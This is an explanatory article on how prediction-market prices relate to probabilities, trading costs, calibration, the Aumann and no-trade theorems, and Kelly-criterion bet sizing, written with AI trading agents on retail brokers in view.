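# Betting on one's own estimate against a market price, and the risks when an overconfident AI agent does it

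## What a market price says and what it means to bet against it

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, such as a cut in interest rates or a team's victory. Traders and journalists read a contract's price as the probability of the event. Someone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies may have found a bargain or may be wrong, and has to decide whether to bet and how much. In 1956 John Kelly, a mathematician at AT&T, published a rule for how much to bet. The rule assumes the bettor's estimate is correct, but much of the trouble in practice comes from wrong estimates.

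AI agents now also decide whether to bet against a market price. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, including placing bets or trades, without a person approving each one. On 27 May, the US retail broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to such agents. Customers could connect an agent of their choice to a separate account, and the agent could trade with whatever money they put there. At launch it could trade only shares, with contracts on events "coming soon". The company's risk notice warns that customers could lose their entire investment and that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced a version built into its app for people with no technical skill, and said that more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts. The new version asks the customer to approve each trade,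 but the customer can switch that off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of the roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, whereas Robinhood's announcement said eligible customers in the United States would get it "soon". The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

### The contract and its price

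The basic contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader can buy Yes or No at a price between 1 and 99 cents. The exact wording matters. In an example from Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, a contract on "more than 100" pays nothing if the figure is exactly 100, while a contract on "100 or more" pays in full. The exchange decides the outcome from a data source named in the terms, and its decision is final even if a news site shows something else. An agent can therefore lose money on a correct forecast if the event it forecast differs slightly from the one in the contract.

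Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* explains that the exchange pairs a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, who together put up the dollar that the winner receives. For example, one might pay 60 cents and the other 40. No bookmaker funds the payout, so before fees, whatever one trader gains the other loses.

The argument for reading a market price as a probability is that trading pushes the price toward the contract's average payout. If an event has a 40% chance, a Yes contract on it pays 40 cents on average. People can profit by buying Yes below that price, which pushes it up, or by buying No above it, which pushes it down. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists the conditions this argument requires: traders who are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs, competition among them, no fees, and enough money in the market to trade against. Real markets fall short of all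 of these to some degree.

Once traders hold different beliefs, the price becomes a kind of average. In a simple benchmark that *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses, each trader buys in proportion to the gap between their own belief and the price, and the price settles at

price = (sum of each trader's weight × belief) ÷ (sum of the weights),

where a trader's weight is how much they buy for a given gap. If one trader believes 0.30 and has three times the weight of another who believes 0.70, the price is (3 × 0.30 + 0.70) ÷ 4 = 0.40. Neither of them thinks the chance is 40%. The price also leans toward whoever brings the most money, who may or may not be the best informed.

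Researchers disagree about how closely the price tracks the plain average of traders' beliefs. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Charles Manski argued that the usual reading of prices had little theory behind it. If traders are indifferent to risk and put all their money on the side they prefer, a price of q is compatible with any average belief between q² and 2q − q². At a price of 0.40, that range runs from 0.16 to 0.64, which is too wide to be of much use. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, that under a broad class of more realistic assumptions the price is usually close to the average. Manski's range assumes that traders bet everything they own on one contract, so it is better read as a warning about the theory than as a description of actual markets. Even a price that matched the average belief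 exactly could be inaccurate, because the beliefs themselves could be mistaken.

### The order book, the spread and the fee

A contract on an exchange has at least two prices, not the single number used so far. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces the order book, the list of standing offers, for one contract on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. The contract paid out if US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure was released, the cheapest Yes on offer (the ask) cost 32 cents, and the most anyone offered to pay for a Yes (the bid) was 28 cents. The 4-cent gap is the spread. A trader who bought a Yes at 32 cents and immediately sold it would get 28 cents back.

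Kalshi's *orderbook responses* notes that a bid for Yes at some price is also an offer to sell No at 1 dollar minus that price, so the 28-cent bid for Yes was also an offer to sell No at 72 cents. Buying one Yes and one No would have cost 1.04 dollars, and the pair was certain to pay exactly 1 dollar.

Analysts usually take the midpoint of the bid and ask as the market's probability, which here was 30%. Kalshi's website displayed the price of the last trade, 28%. An agent with an estimate of 31% would have thought the contract underpriced by either figure, but it would have lost money on average by buying at the ask of 32 cents, even if its estimate was right. Only 105 contracts were available at that price, and an agent buying more would have had to pay 33 cents for the rest.

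A trader who dislikes the ask can post their own offer, say at 30 cents, and wait. Kalshi calls that trader a maker and anyone who accepts a standing offer a taker. The maker gets a better price but may never get the trade. Bürgi and colleagues found that up to April 2025, takers lost an average of 31% per contract and makers about 10%. These averages count every contract equally, however much money was in it, and they are heavily influenced by very cheap contracts, which did badly.

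Traders pay fees on top of the spread. Kalshi's filing with the US regulator sets the fee at 0.07 × q × (1 − q) dollars per contract, where q is the price in dollars, with the total rounded up to the next cent. InGame (2026), a trade publication, still gave the same formula in September 2026. Before rounding, the fee is highest on a 50-cent contract, at 1.75 cents, and falls as the price moves toward either end; on a 40-cent contract it is 1.68 cents. In Robinhood's example, the fee is a flat 2 cents, split equally between the exchange and the broker, so a 47-cent contract costs 49 cents.

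### Apparent edge and real edge

Take an event whose Yes contract costs 0.40, and an agent that puts the chance at 0.55. Let q stand for the market price and p for the agent's own estimate. A third number, p*, is the true probability, which nobody observes directly. If the agent buys one contract, it either gains 60 cents or loses 40. Its average profit is

p* × 0.60 − (1 − p*) × 0.40 = p* − 0.40.

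The agent's average profit per contract is its real edge, p* − q, which does not depend on its estimate, p. The agent doesn't know p*, so it sees only its apparent edge, p − q, which is 15 cents per contract. The table gives the average profit in cents for three possible values of p*. The last column assumes that 40 cents was the midpoint of a 4-cent spread, so the agent paid 42.

| True probability | Before costs | After Kalshi's fee | After the fee and half the spread |
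|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +15.0 | +13.3 | +11.3 |
| 0.475 | +7.5 | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| 0.40 | 0 | −1.7 | −3.7 |

In the top row, the agent was right, and the bet had an expected profit of 15 cents on a 40-cent outlay, a return of 37.5%. In the middle row, the true probability was halfway between the agent's estimate and the market price, so the expected profit was only 7.5 cents. In the bottom row, the market was right, so the bet had no expected profit before costs and an expected loss after them. The true probability could also be below 0.40, in which case the agent would lose money on average even before costs. Costs matter most when the edge is small. In the middle row, the fee and half the spread reduce the expected profit from 7.5 cents to less than 4.

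The agent cannot tell these cases apart when it bets, because the price, its estimate and its apparent edge are the same in each. It then either wins 60 cents or loses 40, and both results are quite likely in all three cases.

Whelan (2026), in *The Kelly Criterion*, lecture notes for a course on betting markets, shows how badly an apparent edge can mislead. He simulated bettors whose beliefs equalled the true probability plus a small random error, typically about 2 percentage points and as likely to be too high as too low. These estimates were good by any ordinary standard, but the bookmaker knew the true probabilities and added a 4% profit margin, so every bet had a negative real edge. The bettors still found many bets that looked profitable, because their errors sometimes lifted their estimates above the probability implied by the bookmaker's price. Those who sized their stakes by Kelly's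 rule, which bets only when the apparent edge is positive, lost 8% of their wealth over 52 bets. The simulation is something of a worst case, because real bookmakers and markets do not know the true probabilities.

### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, about 40% of the events to which it gives a 40% probability occur. If the agent in the example makes many forecasts of 0.55 and those events happen 47.5% of the time, its calibration error is 7.5 points, which equals the half of its apparent edge that turned out not to exist.

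Kalshi's market prices do fairly well on the same test. Bürgi and colleagues compared about 314,000 prices, counting both sides of each trade, with what happened. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and in the middle of the range the share of winners scattered around the price. The straight line they fitted to the Yes contracts implies that a 40-cent Yes lost only about 0.4 cents on average before fees. At the extremes, cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied and expensive ones slightly more often, a pattern known as favourite–longshot bias. The bias is small in cents but can be large relative to the price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is only 2 cents too high, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. In this data, buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60%. The data end in April 2025, and the bias seemed to be weakening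 by then.

Accuracy is a different property: how close the forecasts come to the outcomes, event by event. Two scores are standard, and for both of them lower is better. The Brier score is the squared error,

(forecast − outcome)²,

with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.55 for an event that happens scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened,

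−ln(probability given to the actual outcome),

which for the same forecast is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. The two differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The log score for the same miss is 4.6, and it has no maximum: giving 100% to something that fails to happen scores infinity. Kelly's rule for stakes rests on the same logarithm, and a bettor who stakes everything on a supposed certainty and loses is in much the same position.

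Neither score means much unless we know how hard the questions were. Even a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.24 on events that each have a true probability of 0.40. Asterisk (2026), a magazine, ran into this problem in an analysis of several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on politics, economics and other matters of public interest. It compared similar markets on the same platform, and reported calibration error and Brier score separately. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. The analysis found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets, so an agent cannot assume that a heavily traded market is accurate or that a lightly traded one is easy to beat.

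A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have no edge over the market. Suppose fifty events each have a true probability of 0.70 and another fifty each have 0.10, so that about forty of the hundred will happen. Someone who knows only this base rate and says 0.40 every time is calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.24. Someone who can tell the two groups apart and says 0.70 or 0.10 is also calibrated, and scores a better 0.15. If the contracts are priced at 70 and 10 cents, matching the true probabilities, the base-rate forecaster will buy No in the first group and Yes in the second, seeing an edge of 30 cents on every contract when the real edge is zero.

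## Whether disagreeing with the price is a reason to bet

The base-rate forecaster saw a 30-cent edge on every contract because it ignored the information reflected in the prices. Two theorems support a more general argument against betting on a disagreement with the price. One is about people who learn that they disagree, and the other is about people who find someone willing to take the other side of a bet. Both rest on strong assumptions, so the argument applies to a real market only to the extent that those assumptions hold there.

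### Agreeing to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and see different evidence, their new probabilities must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person would give before seeing any evidence. The new probabilities are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

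To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann says 55% and Ben says 40%. Ann would say 55% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so the event's probability across all those situations is 55%. Ben would say 40% in every one of them, so the probability across the same situations is 40%. The event cannot have both probabilities, so these two estimates cannot be common knowledge.

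Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Ann tosses it once and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben tosses it once and gets tails, so he puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreeing is harder if neither Ann nor Ben knows how often the other tossed the coin. Ann's estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, and Ben's estimate of 1/3 could come from one tail in one toss or one head in four. If Ann had one toss and Ben had four, their combined evidence is two heads in five tosses, and the right answer is 3/7, about 0.43. If Ann had four and Ben had one, it is 4/7, about 0.57. Aumann's result implies that they would still reach agreement if they kept exchanging revised estimates.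 An agent looking at a market price is in a similar position, because the price does not show how much evidence is behind it. It would be a mistake for the agent to assume that it has more evidence than the market.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. Their traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret new evidence, and have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, so nobody has any risk left to insure against. Each trader then receives private information. When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable. Milgrom and Stokey proved that under these conditions the private information cannot lead to any trade. *Learning and belief based trade* notes that David Kreps and Jean Tirole proved versions for traders who are indifferent to risk.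 Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example of how a willingness to trade reveals information. In prediction-market terms, one trader is thinking of buying Yes at 50 cents and another of buying No at 50 cents. The event's chance depends on which of five situations holds, and each trader can only partly tell the situations apart.

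| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of the event | Yes trader knows it is | No trader knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose situation 3 holds. The Yes trader knows only that it is 3 or 4, and estimates a 67% chance of the event. The No trader knows only that it is 2 or 3, and estimates a 33% chance. Each appears to have an edge of about 17 cents, so they trade if both trust their own estimates.

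Now suppose that both traders think about what the other's acceptance means. In situation 1, the No trader knows that the event has an 80% chance and refuses. So if the Yes trader knows it is 1 or 2 and the No trader accepts, it must be 2, where Yes is a bad buy at 50 cents. The Yes trader therefore refuses whenever it is 1 or 2. By the same reasoning, the Yes trader refuses in situation 5, so the No trader refuses whenever it is 4 or 5. Both would accept only in situation 3, where the chance is exactly 50%. The 17-cent edge has then disappeared for both, so neither should trade if there is any fee.

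The apparent edge disappears only when the trader follows the full chain of reasoning. In situation 3, a Yes trader who takes just one step might check whether a No trader who trusts their own number would accept the bet in both situations 3 and 4. The No trader would, so their acceptance seems to reveal nothing, and the Yes trader goes ahead.

### Where the assumptions fail

People trade in enormous volumes, so at least one of the assumptions must be false in practice. It matters which one is false, because only some of these failures give an agent a reason to bet.

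Common knowledge is the theorem's most fragile assumption. Aumann gave an example in which two people know each other's probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, and rationally keep them, because one is unsure whether the other knows both numbers. On an anonymous exchange, traders don't know who is on the other side or how well they reason. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes traders can all calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves out how trading produces that price. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a description of markets, but if some traders reason badly, the agent may be one of them.

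Traders may also have different priors. Aumann discussed John Harsanyi's view that rational people should differ only because they have seen different information. He noted that people who respect each other often disagree anyway, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors. Milgrom and Stokey show that different priors alone don't explain trading on private news. If traders agree on what new evidence would mean, their different starting probabilities for the event lead to a first round of trading, but private news leads to none after that. When two people bet because their priors differ, both expect to profit but at most one has a real edge, so an agent in this position needs some reason to think its own prior is better.

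A stronger reason to expect profitable bets comes from the cost of research. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody could earn back what the research cost. People would stop doing it, and prices would then have nothing to reflect. They concluded that a working market has "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In their model, some traders pay a cost c to learn about an asset's payoff, while others just watch the price. Random changes in the asset's supply stop the price from revealing everything. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well, which happens when

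(uncertainty given only the price) ÷ (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and uncertainty means the variance of the payoff. If ac is 0.05, people who rely on the price face about 11% more variance than people who do the research. As the cost falls toward zero, so does the difference.

In this model, traders can make money from research, but on average only enough to cover its cost. This is a concern for an agent whose research consists of searching the news, because the model implies that cheap research leaves little to gain, and language models have made this kind of research cheap for everyone.

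Some people trade for reasons other than profit. An importer who would suffer from a new tariff might pay 45 cents for a Yes contract on it while thinking the chance is 40%, because the contract works as insurance. If that estimate is right, the seller gains 5 cents on average without knowing anything the importer does not. Others bet for fun. Asterisk found that roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume comes from sports, and that over 80% of Polymarket's comes from sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Economists call people who trade without relevant information noise traders, and their losses can fund other people's research. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised.

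Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests that a market full of gamblers isn't necessarily easy to beat. The gamblers add noise to the price, which makes research more profitable, so more traders do it. In the model, the price ends up exactly as informative as before.

### When the price is not the average belief

An agent may also doubt that the price means what people take it to mean, as Manski warned. Suppose each trader has 3 dollars and puts it all on one side of a contract at 75 cents. A Yes buyer gets 4 contracts, and a No buyer, paying 25 cents, gets 12. Every Yes needs a matching No, so there must be three Yes buyers for each No buyer. So 75% of traders think the chance is above 75%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski applied this to a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003, which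 traded at 75 cents in October 2002. The traders' average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%.

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, traders choose how much to stake. If they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's rule does, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. For other common attitudes to risk, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* finds that the price is typically within a percentage point of the average when beliefs span a range of 10 points. The gap is larger near 0% and 100%, or when beliefs vary more. The paper tests this on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of poll respondents thought he was more likely to win. The average belief that fits both figures is between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumptions about risk and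 the spread of beliefs.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post replying to Manski, argued that supporters of prediction markets only need the price to be a good predictor, whether or not it equals the average belief. A bettor's real edge does not depend on the average belief either, so a gap between that average and the price is not enough to justify a bet.

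Trading costs can keep a price away from the true probability even when traders know that probability. In the earlier example, a Yes with a midpoint of 40 cents cost almost 44 cents to buy. Someone who knew the true probability was 43% would lose money on average by buying at the ask, so the price could stay 3 cents too low. The type of fee also matters. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan studied a model in which the price would equal the true probability without fees. In that model, a fee on winnings generally moves the price away from the true probability, while an equal trading fee on both sides does not.

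The time until a contract pays out has a similar effect. Suppose an event a year from now has a 97% chance and a savings account pays 4%. A Yes contract that pays no interest is then worth about 93 cents today (0.97 ÷ 1.04). An agent that correctly estimates the chance at 97% would seem to have an edge of 4 cents, but it would earn about as much by leaving the money in the bank. A No contract would cost 7 cents despite having only a 3% chance of paying out, and traders could correct that price only by locking up 93 cents for a year. Bürgi and colleagues report that Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern on the InTrade exchange. Long before the outcome, contracts on unlikely events were too expensive and those on likely events too cheap, but prices close to the end showed no significant bias.

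Delay cannot fully explain the favourite–longshot bias, because Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi within ten days of closing. It appeared even in the most heavily traded fifth of markets. Their model reproduces the bias with modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances.

An agent might therefore try a simple rule, such as selling cheap contracts and buying expensive ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, give reasons for caution. They calculated what each purchase in about 588 million Polymarket trades would have earned before fees if the buyer had held it to the end. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, though the margin of error ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss was 6% when each contract counted equally. When the researchers grouped related contracts,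 such as those on different candidates in one election, and counted each group equally, these purchases gained 4%. Cheap contracts lost money in politics and crypto but not in sports.

The favourite-longshot bias can reverse. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that cheap contracts in Polymarket's daily temperature markets were overpriced mainly long before the market resolved. In the last 12 hours, overpriced favourites were the larger error. Simple corrections to the prices did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. An agent betting on the bias therefore needs evidence from the kind of market it is trading in.

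### Deferring to the price or trusting one's own reasoning

The case for deferring to the price holds even without the full theorems. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that people who persist in disagreeing usually assume that they reason better than others, an assumption they would not accept from anyone else. Gregory Lewis argued similarly in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that when equally qualified people disagree, none of them should give an opinion extra weight because it is their own. The case for deference is stronger in a market, because people who trade on bad opinions lose money.

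Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, argued against general deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thought one should look at an institution's incentives before trusting it. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed was too tight. The bank's officials did not get rich by choosing the right policy, and an outsider who knew better could not make money by correcting it, so Yudkowsky saw no strong reason to assume the bank was right. But he did not expect to outguess the prices of heavily traded shares, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading. House prices can stay too high for longer, because it is hard to bet on their fall.

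Defenders of deference reply that someone who wrongly believes an institution is broken can make the same argument about incentives and find it just as convincing. Yudkowsky answers that a rule of deference also stops people with good judgment from using it, and that people should test their judgment by placing bets and admitting mistakes. That is reasonable advice for small stakes, but it does not justify a large bet by an agent with no track record.

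On prediction markets, the two camps are closer than their general positions suggest. People can bet on either side, and mistakes cost money, so by Yudkowsky's own standard an agent should usually defer to the price when correcting it would earn a lot of money. His argument gives more room for independent judgment in small markets. Asterisk describes Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19, which averaged only 8,000 dollars in trading per market, so an expert on epidemics had little reason to correct the price. One asked whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. A single surprise does not show that 3% was wrong, but Asterisk found several big misses in these markets.

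An agent can average the price and its own estimate instead of choosing between them. But it still has to decide how much weight to give its own estimate, and to do that it needs to know why the two differ.

### A test before betting

Before betting, an agent should be able to name the information it has that the price does not reflect, and explain why nobody has already traded on it. "My model gives 55%" only restates the disagreement. Suppose the contract is on next month's inflation figure, and the agent's reason is that petrol prices have risen. Everyone interested in the contract has had the same data for weeks, so this is a weak reason to bet even though it may be true and relevant. A correction that the statistics agency published a minute ago is a better reason, and the agent can check whether the price has moved since. A close reading of the contract's terms might also qualify in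 a small market where few traders have read them.

Some of the reasons nobody else has traded may also apply to the agent. If others have left a price alone because fees would use up the profit, or because the money would be tied up for a year, the agent should probably leave it alone too. To justify a bet, the reason has to be one that stops other people but not the agent, such as a market too small to interest professionals but large enough for a bet of the agent's size.

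Language models can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, including these two, so the agent should give an answer that a person could check, such as a specific document and when it appeared. If it cannot, it should assume that the price already reflects what it knows, and it should not bet.

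## How much to stake when the estimate is right: the Kelly criterion

An agent with a good reason to bet still has to decide how much of its bankroll (the money it has available for betting) to stake. In the simplest case, its estimate is correct, so p = p*. Suppose the event in the earlier example of a 40-cent Yes contract really has a 55% chance of happening.

### Why the agent should not stake everything

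Each dollar staked on Yes buys 2.5 contracts, which pay $1.375 on average. An agent that wants as much money as possible on average should therefore stake its whole bankroll on this bet and on every later bet like it. After ten such bets, its average bankroll is about 24 times what it started with. That average comes entirely from the roughly 1 in 400 chance that the agent wins all ten and multiplies its bankroll by more than 9,500, because it has nothing left if it loses even one.

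With more all-in bets, the average amount of money keeps rising, but the chance of having any left keeps falling towards zero. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears baseball results before anyone else, over a private wire that sometimes transmits the wrong result. Betting everything on each message would maximise the gambler's expected money, but he "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely". Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, points out that making the smallest allowed bet every time minimises the chance of ruin, but also the expected gain.

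### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Suppose the agent stakes the same fraction f of its current bankroll on every bet. With a bankroll of 1, it buys f/q contracts. If the event happens, the bankroll becomes

1 − f + f/q = 1 + f(1 − q)/q,

and if it does not, the bankroll becomes 1 − f. Over many bets these multipliers are multiplied together, so their logarithms add up. The share of bets that win settles near p, and the average change in the logarithm per bet settles near

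g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Kelly chose the logarithm because it gives the growth rate, and said that his choice had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

p(1 − q) ÷ (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f).

Multiplying out and cancelling terms leaves

f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q).

This is the Kelly fraction, which equals the apparent edge divided by the profit on a winning contract. In the example it is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%, so an agent with 1,000 dollars would spend 250 dollars on 625 contracts. The table compares this stake with others, assuming the same bet is available 100 times.

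| Share of bankroll staked | Average gain per bet | Growth rate per bet | Median bankroll after 100 bets, starting from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 4.7% | 3.4% | $31,300 |
| 25% | 9.4% | 4.6% | $96,500 |
| 50% | 18.8% | −0.4% | $660 |
| 75% | 28.1% | −20.9% | less than 1 cent |
| 100% | 37.5% | minus infinity | $0 |

In the table, the average gain keeps rising with the stake, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of 25% and turns negative at about 49%. At a stake of 50%, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.75 and a loss halves it, so a win and a loss together leave the agent with 87.5% of its bankroll. Staking more than the Kelly fraction is called overbetting, and enough of it ruins a bettor even when every bet is favourable. In Thorp's example, a coin lands heads 53% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. The Kelly fraction is 6%, and anyone who keeps staking more than about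 12% will eventually lose nearly everything.

The Kelly stake depends on the price as well as the edge. With an edge of 15 cents, it is 16% of the bankroll on a 5-cent contract but 75% on an 80-cent contract, because the 80-cent contract loses only 5% of the time if the estimate is right. For a bet on No, the agent uses the No price and the chance of No in the formula, which gives (q − p) ÷ q. Trading costs reduce the stake. If the agent pays 42 cents plus Kalshi's fee, each contract costs about 43.7 cents, and the Kelly fraction falls from 25% to 20%.

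Kelly's argument assumes that the bettor can reinvest winnings. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, since a loss one week doesn't reduce what he can bet the next. The same would apply to an agent that gets a fixed allowance for each bet and hands back the proceeds.

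### Growth as a contest between two forecasts

If the agent stakes the Kelly fraction, a win multiplies its bankroll by p/q, which is 1.375 in the example, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 0.75. In both cases the multiplier is the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by the probability the price implied for that outcome.

The agent could also place the same bet by spending its entire bankroll in line with its own probabilities, 55% on Yes and 45% on No. With 1,000 dollars, it would get 1,375 Yes contracts and 750 No contracts. A Yes and a No together always pay 1 dollar, so 750 pairs are equivalent to 750 dollars in cash. The other 625 Yes contracts cost 250 dollars, as before. Kelly noted that a gambler who bets this way "ignores the posted odds", though the price still determines how many contracts the money buys.

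The multipliers also give the growth rate for any true probability p*, whether or not the agent's estimate is right:

growth = p* ln(p/q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

To see what this depends on, write ln(p/q) as ln(p*/q) − ln(p*/p), and do the same for the second logarithm. The formula becomes

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a forecast b is from a true probability a:

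D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The divergence is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and positive otherwise. It is also the average log-score penalty for forecasting b instead of a. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test in which language models bet on football matches, states the identity in this form.

An agent that stakes the full Kelly fraction therefore grows its bankroll only if, by this measure, its estimate is closer to the truth than the price is. Its growth rate equals the market's average log score minus the agent's. In the example, these scores are 0.734 and 0.688, and the difference of 0.046 is the 4.6% growth rate in the table. If the agent's probability is correct, the second divergence is zero and the bankroll grows as fast as the market's error allows. If the price is also correct, the growth rate is zero.

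A forecast can be closer to the true probability in percentage points but further from it by this measure. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 1% is off by 9 points and a forecast of 20% is off by 10. But the divergence is about 0.14 for the 1% forecast and 0.04 for the 20% forecast, because the first forecaster treats something that happens one time in ten as nearly impossible.

Kelly's paper was mainly about communication. Claude Shannon had defined how much information a noisy channel carries, and Kelly wanted to show that this quantity was meaningful even when nobody was encoding messages. He found that at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the information rate of his private wire.

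### How long the long run is

Kelly proved that his gambler would eventually get ahead of anyone who staked a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open whether a bettor could do better by varying the fraction. Thorp summarises a more general result that Leo Breiman proved in 1961, that the Kelly bettor's bankroll eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of the bankroll from any essentially different strategy. As a bettor's goal becomes very large, Kelly betting also takes the least time on average to reach it.

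Thorp, a mathematician, learned of Kelly's paper from Shannon in 1960 and used its rule to size his bets when counting cards at blackjack. He later applied it to sports and securities. In 1994 he tested another researcher's sports-betting system with a bankroll of $50,000, using Kelly's rule to set the stakes. After 101 days it had made a profit of $123,000, compared with the about $89,000 the model had predicted. Thorp attributed the difference partly to luck and partly to deliberately cautious estimates. The test shows that the rule can work for someone with a real edge, but it is a single record from someone who already had reason to expect an edge.

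"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. Thorp compares bettors on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 flips, someone staking 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone staking 1%. That chance rises to 84% after 40,000 flips and 98% after 160,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the long run can be long for risky ventures, though a moderate number of bets may be enough when the risk is low. With the 40-cent contract, where the edge is much larger, full Kelly has an 84% chance of being ahead of half Kelly after about 180 bets, but few agents will find that many separate bets with a real edge of 15 cents.

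### How far the bankroll can fall

Even with the right probabilities, Kelly betting produces large swings in the bankroll. Thorp shows that, for a long series of small bets, the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll is x. A Kelly bettor therefore has a 50% chance of being down by half at some point, and a 10% chance of being down by 90%.

This follows from the reciprocal of the bankroll, which starts at 1 if the bankroll does. A Kelly bet multiplies the reciprocal by q/p with probability p and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The average multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1, so the average reciprocal stays at 1 however many bets the agent makes. If the agent stops once its bankroll falls to half, the reciprocal is then at least 2. Since the average is still 1, this can happen in at most half of all cases. With small bets the chance is almost exactly half. With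 stakes as large as 25% it is somewhat lower, because a loss often takes the bankroll below half rather than exactly to it.

The rule applies again at every level the bankroll reaches, so an agent that has turned $1,000 into $50,000 still has about a 50% chance of dropping to $25,000 at some point.

Staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, known as fractional Kelly, reduces this risk sharply. If the agent stakes c times the Kelly fraction, with c below 2, the chance of ever falling to a share x is

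x^(2/c − 1).

At half Kelly (c = 0.5), the chance that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x³. The chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll drops from 50% at full Kelly to 12.5%, and the chance of ever losing 90% drops from 10% to 0.1%. The chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it rises from 2/3 to 8/9. In the same approximation, the growth rate is c(2 − c) times the maximum, so half Kelly gives three quarters of the maximum. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew of strongly preferred something near half Kelly.

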